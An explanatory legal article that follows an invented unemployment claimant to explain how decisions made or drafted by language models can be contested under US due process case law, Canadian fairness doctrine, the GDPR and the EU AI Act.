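# Contesting a Decision Made by a Language Model

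## What does it mean to contest a language model's decision?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that continues whatever text someone gives it. Agencies, employers, insurers and online platforms now use these models to make, recommend or explain decisions about people, such as whether a benefit claim succeeds or which job applicants get an interview. Contesting one of these decisions means arguing that it is wrong and that whoever made it should reverse it. What a person needs to make that argument depends on how the model produced its output and what part the output played in the decision, and a person can seldom learn either from the letter announcing the result.

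In an invented case, Ms. Hale packed orders on the day shift at a warehouse until her employer moved her to nights. She had nobody to look after her small child at night, so she quit and claimed unemployment benefits. In her state, a worker who quits gets benefits only if she had "good cause", which includes a substantial change of hours. The agency handling her claim is the deployer, meaning the body that uses a model to decide about people. It gives a language model the policy, Hale's claim form and a statement in which her employer wrongly says she worked nights from the start. Hale also has a text message from her manager telling her to take the night shift or not come back, but the claim form has no place to attach it. Some days later, the agency sends her a letter denying the claim on the grounds that she left voluntarily and without good cause.

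### From a case file to "deny"

The agency's software joins its instructions, the policy and the case file into one long text, the prompt. The model splits this text into tokens, which are mostly words and parts of words, and computes how likely each token it knows is to come next. The software picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the model computes again. They produce "approve" or "deny" in the same way as any other word. In *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a legal study of such models in public administration, Pesch (2025) points out that they work with statistical relationships between words and contain no explicit rules for anyone to read. Nobody can therefore trace with certainty which part of the input led to which part of the output.

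Chance enters when the software picks the next word-piece. Suppose that after the word "Decision:" the model gives "deny" a probability of 70 percent and "approve" 30 percent. If the software draws at random according to those probabilities, about three in ten runs on Hale's unchanged file will end in approval. Each output drawn this way is called a sample, and her letter reports only one. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the split becomes roughly 84 to 16, and at T = 2 roughly 60 to 40. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely word-piece, so a setting of zero always produces "deny", which makes the denial easier to repeat but no better justified.

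Deployers do not always control this setting. Anthropic tells customers in its documentation for Claude Fable 5.2 to leave temperature out of their requests. It also says there that the model's "thinking" is always on and that the model determines how much to do. Thinking is text that a model writes while working towards its answer. When the deployer can read this text, it is called visible reasoning, or chain of thought. The model generates each word-piece of its reasoning from the text before it, so if it happens to treat the employer's statement as settled early on, the verdict may well follow from that. Some prompts require the decision before the reasons, so the model generates the reasons from text that already contains the verdict.

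Neither arrangement guarantees a faithful explanation, i.e., one that names the factors that produced the decision. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) attributes the models' unreliability, including omissions of critical information, to their reliance on random prediction. This probably overstates the role of chance, because a model at temperature zero can also miss a document, and will then miss it more consistently across runs.

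### Four roles for the model

Hale must first find out what the model was there to do. If it decides alone, its output is the decision, and everything she might contest is in that one run: the instructions, the version of the policy in the prompt, the data in the file, and the sampled output. Kansas has moved partway towards automatic decisions of this kind. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) describes a rebuilt unemployment system in which machines handle "auto-adjudication" and staff concentrate on cases that need human judgment, though the article leaves open whether a language model does the adjudicating.

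Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) uses a model to recommend decisions to the officials who decide appeals over unemployment benefits. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes the process. The agency holds the hearing by video and transcribes it. A Google system compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then sends a recommended decision to an appeals referee, who verifies it. According to the agency's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), referees have full authority over every final decision, and the tool has cut turnaround by up to 75 percent.

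That figure should be read with caution. A later report in The Nevada Independent, *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, describes a tool that the agency was still testing on old appeals. In those tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents, but the agency's director said his staff had since fixed these faults. Officials expected the tool to produce a ruling in five minutes, followed by ten to thirty minutes of human review, compared with ten minutes to several hours for a ruling without it. A more recent opinion piece in The Nevada Independent says that the tool is in use, and that claimants cannot opt out and might not know about it.

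A challenger in this position can contest both the draft and the official's use of it. In a philosophical analysis, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) explain that an official may misuse a sound recommendation or correct a bad one, so proof that the model erred does not yet prove that the decision is wrong. They set this problem aside by assuming full automation, which they admit is unrealistic in many fields. The official's job also changes. In the procedure Pesch outlines for building permits, the official assesses a complete draft instead of developing a decision from scratch. Nevada state senator Skip Daly described his worry about this to the Independent: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

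Screening is common in hiring, where employers use AI agents to score and reject résumés before a person reads them (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). If an applicant fails the screen, the model has in effect decided alone. To contest the decision, she would have to challenge a score or a cut-off, possibly one that depends on other people's applications, and she may have no letter to start from.

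The last role is the easiest to mistake for one of the others. Fixed rules make the decision, and the model only explains it. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 models in this role on seven sets of rules, three of them for US benefits. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets were too high. A family that acts on this explanation, reduces its assets and applies again will get a second denial because of the home.

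Arunkumar scored an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cited could reverse the outcome without changing the request itself. On denials with several reasons, the leading commercial models gave useful explanations in 92 to 99 percent of cases, and the smallest group of open models did so in 23 to 70 percent. With four or more independent reasons, the average for the commercial models fell to 84 percent. A family contesting the decision has the same problem as one reapplying. Even if it proves that the agency miscounted its assets, the denial still stands because of the home. The family should contest the set of rules and the data they were applied to, but a poor explanation can lead it to contest only part of these.

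Pesch describes two designs for the permit system. In one, the model writes the whole draft and thereby determines whether the applicant gets the permit. In the other, a separate component determines the result and the model writes reasons for it. The two can look alike from the outside because both can produce the same fluent letter.

### Contest, recourse and justification

Hale could also accept the denial and plan around it. Perhaps her state lets her qualify afresh after ten weeks in a new job. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision next time, while accepting the first as valid. Huang and Grote describe it as cooperative and concerned with a future decision. Contesting concerns a past decision and is adversarial, because the person suspects an error and the institution may have reasons to hide one, since an error can reduce trust in it or expose it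 to liability.

Seeking recourse and contesting a decision require different information. An applicant seeking recourse needs to know what she can change, such as by doing another internship. An applicant contesting a decision often needs to know whether it depended on something she cannot change and the decision-maker should not have considered. For example, learning that he would have got the interview if he were white doesn't help a rejected applicant improve his next application, but it gives him strong grounds to contest the rejection.

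Huang and Grote separate both from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the system at all. The evidence for justification is the system's overall record and its fairness across the population, and the burden of proof falls on developers and deployers rather than on the person, as it does in a contest. Justifying a system does little to settle a contest over one decision. Nevada's contract with Google, for example, required a success rate of 90 percent, meaning that state workers had to judge nine in ten of the tool's decisions correct. Such a figure may help to defend the tool, but a claimant can't use it to find out whether the decision in her own case was correct. Likewise, a model can perform equally well for every demographic group and still discriminate against a particular applicant.

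Other writers use "contestability" more broadly, to cover protection against illegitimate or unaccountable systems in general. Huang and Grote define it more narrowly, as information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They count a review, a correction or a rerun of the procedure as forms of revocation, so their definition is easier to meet than it sounds. It requires only evidence strong enough to trigger a review, which may not be strong enough to overturn the decision. Hale would meet it by showing a serious possibility of error, but would need stronger evidence to get paid.

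Even then, her win might change nothing for the next claimant. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* calls a challenge local if it affects only one case and global if it could also affect future cases.

### Two kinds of wrong decision, three grounds for reversal

To define an error, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, start with a fact that the decision-maker cares about but cannot observe directly, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a student cheated. This fact, y, is either 1 or 0. A decision is normatively correct if it matches y and normatively wrong if it doesn't. "Normative" refers here to the decision-maker's own principle, such as lending to people who will repay, whether or not that principle is a good one.

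Because y is hidden, the decision-maker works from data x about the person. Let p(x) be the true probability that y = 1 given x, and let τ be the decision-maker's chosen threshold. The epistemically correct decision is 1 if p(x) > τ and 0 otherwise, and any other decision is epistemically wrong. The actual system has only an estimate of p and the data on file, and either may be inaccurate.

The denial is normatively wrong if Hale had good cause to leave. It is epistemically wrong if her true data, properly weighed, justified payment. A denial can be normatively wrong without being epistemically wrong. For example, a careful official with accurate but limited records might be right to deny payment based on those records, even though Hale did have good cause to leave.

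The definitions fit a language model less well than they fit a credit score. A lender trains its model on past repayments and sets a cut-off. A language model that reads a policy and writes "deny" might not apply any threshold that a person chose. Although 30 percent of samples would have favoured Hale, that figure does not measure the probability that she had good cause. Whether she did also depends partly on what the law means, and no later event will settle that the way repayment settles a forecast about a loan. The distinction is still useful because an error about the file and an error about the world require different evidence.

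Freiesleben and colleagues name three grounds that should lead a decision-maker to reverse itself by its own standards.

- **Predictive multiplicity** is disagreement about one person among models that are equally well supported. If the agency could just as reasonably have chosen another model, and that model approves Hale's claim, the denial owes something to an arbitrary choice. The extent of the disagreement even sets a minimum for the probability of error, under certain assumptions. Two differing samples from a single model are a separate matter, although they raise a similar suspicion.
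- **Wrong input data** means that the file misstates something and that the correct value would change the result. Hale has to show both that she used to work days and that the model decides differently once the file reflects this. For the latter she needs what-if access, a right to test a limited number of changed inputs on the model.
- **Overruling evidence** consists of facts the system never considered that would reverse the decision if it did. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes or the version history of her essay. Hale has the manager's text message.

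Only overruling evidence comes close to showing a normative error, because it can defeat a decision that was correct on the data the system had. The other two kinds of evidence establish an epistemic error. Overruling evidence also requires the most work from the person, who must explain, often in a negotiation, why the new fact should change the outcome. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, European data protection law arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence.

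Their account deliberately leaves out objections that the rule itself is unjust or the threshold too harsh. The reason is that most disputes never reach a court, and in a negotiation it helps to hold the other side to principles it already professes. But the account doesn't help a claimant who believes that nobody should lose benefits for quitting. It also leaves out objections of bias, though the same person may raise them alongside other objections.

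Hale's chances then depend on four practical tests. The first is whether the letter's explanation is faithful, because otherwise she may use her appeal to rebut something that played no part in the denial. The second is a replay, in which the agency runs the recorded input, model and settings again and checks that they produce the recorded output. The third is a counterfactual run, in which the agency changes one fact in the case (days instead of nights) and sees whether the decision changes. The fourth is an independent review by someone who does not take the first answer as a starting point. Nevada's referees conduct the hearing themselves, but they then check a ruling that a model has drafted.

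## What does due process require?

In the United States, Hale would look first to the Constitution for a right to any of these tests. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the federal government and the states to take anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". Courts worked out most of what this means for benefits long before any agency used a language model. Benefits count as property when a statute entitles everyone who meets its conditions to receive them. The process an agency owes depends on what the person stands to lose and how likely the agency is to get the decision wrong.

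### Notice, rebuttal and an impartial decider

The fullest list of an agency's duties comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments in New York City. When a caseworker and a supervisor agreed that someone was no longer eligible, the city sent that person a letter giving its reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file and could submit a written statement, but could not appear in person until after the payments had stopped. One plaintiff, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, although he insisted that he did not use drugs.

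The Court found no fault with the letter, but it held that the city must also offer a hearing before cutting anyone off. The recipient had to be able to present evidence and arguments orally, confront hostile witnesses, and bring a lawyer if he had one. The official had to be impartial, decide solely on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons and the evidence relied on. The official could have worked on some part of the case earlier, but could not have taken part in the decision under review.

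The Court reasoned that written statements were not enough because most recipients lacked the education to write effectively, and because a person writing in advance cannot fit her argument to the points the official thinks important. Hale is in much the same position when her claim form goes straight to a model. At a hearing she could produce the text message and question her employer about the night shifts.

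Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that the government would now have to keep paying people its own officials believed ineligible, with little hope of getting the money back. The majority accepted that the government probably could not recover such payments, but gave more weight to the fact that an eligible person who loses welfare by mistake has nothing to live on while he waits.

The impartiality rule is hard to apply if the agency uses the same model to draft Hale's denial and, later, the ruling on her appeal. The referee who signs the ruling took no part in the denial, so she appears to satisfy *Goldberg*. But her draft came from the model that drafted the denial she is reviewing. *Goldberg* doesn't settle whether this breaches the rule, but a court could reasonably find that it does, since a new decider is meant to catch mistakes that the old one would repeat.

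### Weighing the risk of error

The Court retreated six years later, when Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors for deciding how much process is due:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

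Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits after a state agency concluded that he had recovered. He wanted a hearing before the payments stopped, and the Court refused him one. Powell reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, and that the decision is usually based on doctors' written reports. The agency had also told Eldridge its tentative view, with reasons, and invited him to reply. He could still have a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, although the wait was more than a year. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that because the payments stopped, the family lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

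Hale is applying for benefits, whereas the plaintiffs in both cases were already receiving them. The Supreme Court has not squarely held that applicants have a protected interest, though many lower courts have. Either way, federal law requires states to offer a fair hearing to anyone whose unemployment claim they deny. If a court weighed her claim under *Mathews*, it would probably find her private interest substantial, because she has lost her wages and has a child to support. The state would reply that she can look for other work, which a disabled worker can hardly do.

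The risk of error is harder to assess. The model's runs on Hale's claim split 70 to 30 between denial and approval, so a single run has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong, whichever answer is right. But Powell wrote that the test concerns error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so the agency would point to its overall record. If its model is right nine times in ten, as Nevada's contract required, the draft is still wrong for one claimant in ten before any official looks at it. Hale's best argument is that her claim depends on whether the agency should believe her or her employer, which makes it much more like a welfare dispute than like Eldridge's case, which depended on medical reports.

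Hale would then have to show the value of each extra safeguard. If the denial letter had named the employer's statement as its evidence, she would have known to send in the text message, and adding that line costs the agency almost nothing. A counterfactual run costs about as much as the original one and would show whether the employer's error affected the result. A hearing costs far more, but it would let her introduce a document that was never in the file, which a rerun can't do. Publishing the model's internal numbers would heavily burden the model's maker and hardly help her. An agency that adopted a model to save hours on every case would also have a weak argument that it can't spare a few minutes on a disputed one. On balance, she has a good claim to the specific letter, the counterfactual run and some form of hearing, though judges must also give "substantial weight" to officials'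 good-faith belief that their procedures are fair.

She might also cite the share of denials that officials reverse on appeal, but that figure depends heavily on what one counts. The parties in *Mathews* offered rates from 3.3 percent overall to 58.6 percent for reconsideration decisions that claimants appealed. Powell considered these rates relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage. A reversal based on new evidence does not show that the first official misjudged the original evidence.

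### Reasons that come too late

If Hale's case reaches a court and the agency is federal, it cannot defend the denial with a better reason than the one in the letter. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the reorganisation of a utility holding company. The company's managers had bought preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans, and the SEC refused to let them convert these shares into stock in the new company, as other holders could. The SEC based its refusal on principles of fairness that it believed courts had established. The Court found that courts had established no such principles and sent the case back. The SEC then reached the same result, this time relying on the statute and its own experience of reorganisations, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

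The 1947 opinion restates the rule that a court must judge an agency's action "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency" and may not substitute better grounds if those fail. The agency must also state its grounds clearly enough that nobody has to guess what they are. Courts are stricter with agencies on this point than with Congress or lower courts. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) observes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never gave, and that an appeals court may affirm a lower court's judgment even if the lower court's reasons were wrong.

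In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to officials' own explanations. The department had ended a program that protected people from deportation if they came to the country as children, and the only reason it gave was that the program was illegal. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in this explanation, a new secretary added policy reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that the rule should bar only late arguments by lawyers. The majority disagreed, "because the problem is the timing, not the speaker". The department could either defend its original reason or make a new decision with new ones.

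Suppose Hale sues, and the agency's lawyers ask the model why it denied her claim. It produces a persuasive paragraph about her failure to request a different shift. Under the reasoning in *Regents*, this explanation comes too late, even though the same model wrote the denial. A stored copy of the visible reasoning from the original run is more useful to the agency, because it existed when the agency acted. But if an official signed the denial, the agency's grounds are presumably those the official adopted, and the official may never have read the model's reasoning.

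The *Chenery* rule does not address whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the decision. If the model generates "deny" first and its reasons a second later, both arrive in the same letter, and the law treats the reasons as given at the same time as the decision. The rule therefore excludes an explanation generated a month later but admits one generated just after the verdict, even if neither is faithful.

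Winning on this ground may not get Hale paid either. The agency can issue the same denial with better reasons, as the SEC did, and a language model can draft them in seconds. Her best reply would be that the U.S. Supreme Court said in 1947 that an agency in this position is "bound to deal with the problem afresh". An agency would not be doing that if it decided to keep the denial and then prompted a model to justify it. *Chenery* governs the review of federal agencies, so Hale would also need to find an equivalent rule in her state's law.

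### Three earlier algorithms in court

The Houston school district rated its teachers by comparing the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. A software company, SAS, calculated the ratings by a secret method. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas wrote that the district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and that in three successive school years it reported removing between 20 and 25 percent of them. A hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating. The district never checked the scores it received. Teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and neither could their expert, who had far more access to the underlying code than they did.

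Smith relied on a case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over traces of cocaine in their urine samples. The samples were destroyed before the controllers could have them tested. An appeals court held that the controllers were entitled to run their own tests, and Smith concluded that the teachers must likewise be able to check their scores. He did not order SAS to reveal its method. If a secret algorithm makes due process impossible, he wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

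The ruling allowed the claim to go to trial, but the teachers lost on everything else. They also argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure of teaching, but Smith replied that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The parties then settled. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended the use of such scores to dismiss teachers in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

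Idaho used software to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described how it worked in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). An assessor filled in a form about the person's needs, and the program started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one plaintiff, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other changes. The state had planned to build the tool from the records of 3,512 people but could use only 733 because so many were faulty, including one that showed a budget of $24 million.

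The state's staff estimated that the tool gave between 10 and 15 percent of people too little, but the state never checked the actual figure. While the state still offered reconsideration by a human, officials raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. That is not the error rate for the whole program, because people with inadequate budgets have the most reason to ask for a review. Judge B. Lynn Winmill still gave it more weight than Powell had given to reversal rates. He also had other evidence supporting the same conclusion, including the faulty records and the lack of testing.

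Appeals did little to correct the errors. Reviewers could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, a phrase that nobody had defined, and they did not tell people why they had lost. The state also kept the assessor's scoring booklet out of hearings because a publisher held the copyright. Weighing the *Mathews* factors, Winmill found that the tool and the appeals both violated due process. He ordered the state to:

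- define the standard in writing and give reasons when a reviewer refused an increase;
- find a competent person to help each participant appeal;
- let participants use the relevant parts of the booklet as evidence;
- work with the plaintiffs on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly.

Implementation has been slow. *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs, reports that a 2016 settlement required a new system and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. In November 2025, the page still described the new system as not in place.

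In Arkansas, people who needed care at home successfully challenged a formula in court without proving it was inaccurate. The state's human services department had replaced nurses' judgments about how many hours of help each person needed with the formula. According to *Contestability*, by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, the state's supreme court held in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) that the department had adopted the formula without giving the public notice that the state's rulemaking statute required. The court upheld a temporary order against using the formula. Because the ruling was about how governments make rules, the department could try again by following the proper steps.

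The legal scholar Danielle Citron had described this danger a decade earlier in *Technological Due Process*. Programmers who translate a policy into code can alter it, which changes an agency's rules without the public notice that a new rule requires. She proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. A change to a language model's prompt can have the same effect. One added sentence telling the model to trust employers' statements could change the result for thousands of claimants. They could cite *Ledgerwood* to argue that the added sentence is a new rule, though a court might well treat a small change of wording as ordinary administration.

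### What carries over to language models

None of these systems was a language model, though one has since come before a federal court in litigation over humanities grants that officials terminated with ChatGPT's help. Some of the reasoning applies to language models unchanged. Neither Winmill's demand for regular testing nor the rule against relying on false data depends on the kind of software an agency uses. Bellovin cites *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), in which a federal appeals court ruled for people whom Michigan had refused welfare because a database wrongly listed felony warrants against them. Hale's complaint about the employer's statement is similar, and she can make it without knowing anything about the model.

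In one respect, a language model is easier to check than Houston's software was. The district told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score too. Hale's agency can rerun her claim alone if it kept the full input and settings and can still use the same version of the model.

But Smith defined an accurate score as one that the vendor's program had calculated correctly from the right data, whether or not it measured good teaching. A successful replay establishes accuracy only in this sense. If the software draws its outputs at random, even this sense is unclear, because both "deny" and "approve" are correct outputs for Hale's file. Her stronger argument is that the disagreement between runs is itself a risk of error under *Mathews*.

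An earlier Idaho notice failed because it gave people "nothing more than the general explanation that several factors may have affected" their budgets, according to a ruling by Winmill quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*. A language model can easily write a letter about Hale's job, her dates and her reasons for leaving. That letter will look adequate to a court even if it leaves out what actually produced the denial. The Idaho software at least had a dollar amount for each answer, so a person could work out how a changed answer would affect her budget, but no such table exists for Hale.

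The problem with older scoring tools was that officials and companies withheld numbers that people could otherwise have read. Rane (2025) argues in *Position* that even full disclosure would not help with the largest models, because their makers cannot fully explain why a model produced a given output. Rane therefore concludes that agencies should not use current AI for any decision that requires due process.

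Rane's objection goes further than the rulings do. Smith and Winmill wanted people to be able to check and rebut the case against them. *Goldberg* required a statement of reasons and evidence, which an official can honestly give after hearing the claimant and weighing the evidence herself, even though nobody can give a full causal account of her thinking either. The objection is much stronger when the model's output is the decision and no person can answer for it.

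### When an official signs

Agencies often reply that a person made the decision and the software only helped. Houston argued that its scores were just one factor for a hearing officer to consider. Smith rejected this, writing that it "beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard the score the district used to identify ineffective teachers.

A Canadian judge took the opposite view. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an immigration officer had refused a work permit with the help of a government program called Chinook, and the applicant wanted to know how the program had affected the result. Falco (2025) reports in *Decisions made by AI* that the court held any use of AI was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. Smith's approach seems better because he looked at how the district's own targets led officials to use the scores. The Canadian ruling would let an agency avoid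 questions about a model by having someone sign its drafts, even if that person had not examined the case.

Canadian law is more generous in some ways. Its duty of fairness comes mainly from judge-made law, and a person does not need a property interest to invoke it. In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that fairness can require written reasons, and it accepted an immigration officer's notes as the reasons for refusing a woman's request to stay. The court then overturned the decision because the notes created an appearance of bias. In them, the officer had called her case a "catastrophe" and complained of Canada's generosity. Falco doubts that judges will detect bias so easily in a model's output.

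He suggests that lawyers demand the information officials gave the software, as part of the record a tribunal must normally produce. For Hale, this would mean seeing the prompt, which contained the employer's false statement. He also suggests arguing that people legitimately expect a human to oversee decisions about them, although no court had tested that argument when he wrote.

### Whom the clause binds

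The US Due Process Clauses restrain only governments. They would not help Hale against the warehouse that moved her to the night shift, and they give no rights to a job applicant whom a private company's model screens out or to a customer whose private insurer refuses a claim.

Even against a government, a person needs a protected interest to claim due process. Houston's teachers had one because their contracts entitled them to their jobs for a fixed term or until the district had good cause to dismiss them. But in a Tennessee case that Smith discusses, a court held that teachers had no protected interest in performance bonuses that their district based on similar scores. The interest usually comes from a statute or a contract, so a legislature can remove the protection from future claimants by making a benefit discretionary.

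## What do data protection, AI and credit laws add?

Data protection law covers private employers and insurers, which the Due Process Clauses do not. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both government agencies and companies. It places duties on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process someone's personal data. If Hale had worked in Vienna, both the benefits agency and a company that later rejected her job application would be controllers. She could ask each how it had reached its decision, and then dispute the answer.

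### From access to contest

Article 15 entitles her to a copy of the personal data that the agency holds about her. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The copy might well be more useful to her than the explanation, because it would show her employer's false statement about her shifts, and she could demand a correction.

Article 22(3) then gives her the right to have a person intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. This is less than the hearing in *Goldberg*. The article does not mention witnesses or an oral hearing, and it sets no test for when the controller must change the decision.

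These rights depend on how the controller justifies using a machine. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, has the person's explicit consent, or is authorised by law. The rights in Article 22(3) apply to the contract and consent exceptions. A benefits agency would normally rely on a law, which must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, so Hale would have to look there for her right to contest. The GDPR's preamble says that safeguards should in any case include human intervention, an explanation and a chance to contest the decision. The preamble is not binding by itself, but it would help her challenge a law that offered none of these.

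### When is a decision "solely" automated?

A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign a model's output. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculated the probability that a person would repay credit, while lenders decided whom to refuse. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision, and the lender could have said that it didn't know how the score was calculated.

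The same reasoning applies to a company that uses a language model to score résumés for employers who reject everyone below a cut-off. It applies less clearly to Nevada's arrangement, because a referee who has conducted the hearing has more information than a lender looking at a score. A European claimant in that position could still argue that the referee drew strongly on the draft, but the court in SCHUFA did not say how much independent work a person must do for a decision to fall outside Article 22.

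### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU explained what "meaningful information" requires. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the score showed very good credit standing, so it could hardly explain why the operator had refused her.

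CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic. The company sued, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. Although that ruling was final, the city of Vienna refused to enforce it, on the grounds that the company had already told CK enough. The company had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK went to court again, and the court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's minimum was:

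- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth and address;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK had first won.

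The Court of Justice found that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and the result. The controller must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from this duty.

Sending CK the formula or a detailed description of every step would not have been enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that, in a case like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to say how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The company might tell her, for example, that she would have passed with a different address. She could then object that an address doesn't show whether she pays her bills, an objection she would have struggled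 to make from the formula alone.

The words "actually applied" matter most for language models, because they require a faithful explanation. A clear account of a calculation that did not lead to the refusal would not be enough. The court held that if the real assessment differed from the one the company had described to CK, the company had to explain the difference.

CK may still be unable to check the explanation herself. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to do so, but the Court of Justice did not require that. She can check her own data for errors. If the company says the other information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show that material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice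 ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. In Houston, Judge Smith left the vendor's trade secrets undisclosed and let the teachers challenge the policy instead. The European approach lets an authority or court examine the method, which is useful if they can tell from it what produced the score.

### Could the deployer of a language model comply?

Suppose Hale's Viennese agency receives the same request. If it kept the prompt, it can easily tell her which data it used. But the model received the whole file, so the list would name every document in it, including those that made no difference. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the court, describes a slightly higher standard, under which she must also understand how the controller used her data.

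The agency can also describe much of the procedure. It knows its instructions, the policy it supplied, the model's name and what the official did afterwards. If the software drew the answer at random, that was also part of the procedure actually applied. An honest explanation would then include the fact that about three in ten runs on Hale's file would have ended in approval.

The principles are harder to disclose. If the prompt included an instruction to believe employers unless a document contradicted them, the agency can disclose that instruction, though the model may not have followed it. If the prompt had no such instruction, nobody chose a principle for weighing Hale's word against her employer's. The agency could ask the model what principle it used, but the answer might not reflect how it actually reached the decision. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" had much the same defect.

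The remaining option is to follow the court's suggestion about changed data. The agency could run the claim a hundred times as it stands and a hundred times with "days" in place of "nights". If denials fell from 70 to 20, it could tell Hale so in one sentence, and she would know what to contest. This is probably the most realistic way to comply, though the court said only that a national court could accept it for profiling such as credit scoring. The agency would also choose which facts to vary. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a surprising result of this kind reveals an error somewhere among similar cases but doesn't prove that this decision is wrong.

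A deployer that keeps full records and reruns disputed cases could make a reasonable attempt at meeting the standard, but one that only forwards the model's own reasons would probably fall short. Rane would ban systems that nobody can explain from decisions that require due process. The judgment does not ban them, but a deployer that could not explain a decision would be in breach whenever someone asked for an explanation.

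Hale might also ask for the model's visible reasoning. The Court of Justice treated the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet had generated as personal data to which CK could demand access. Recorded reasoning about Hale's claim looks similar, so Hale could argue that the judgment covers it too, but this is not settled law.

### A right that applies on paper

When an official plays a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the controller has no firm duty to explain the logic under Article 15(1)(h). Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is also meant to cover such decisions. Under the current text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision only has to be based on the system's output, so the right still applies when an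 official has signed it.

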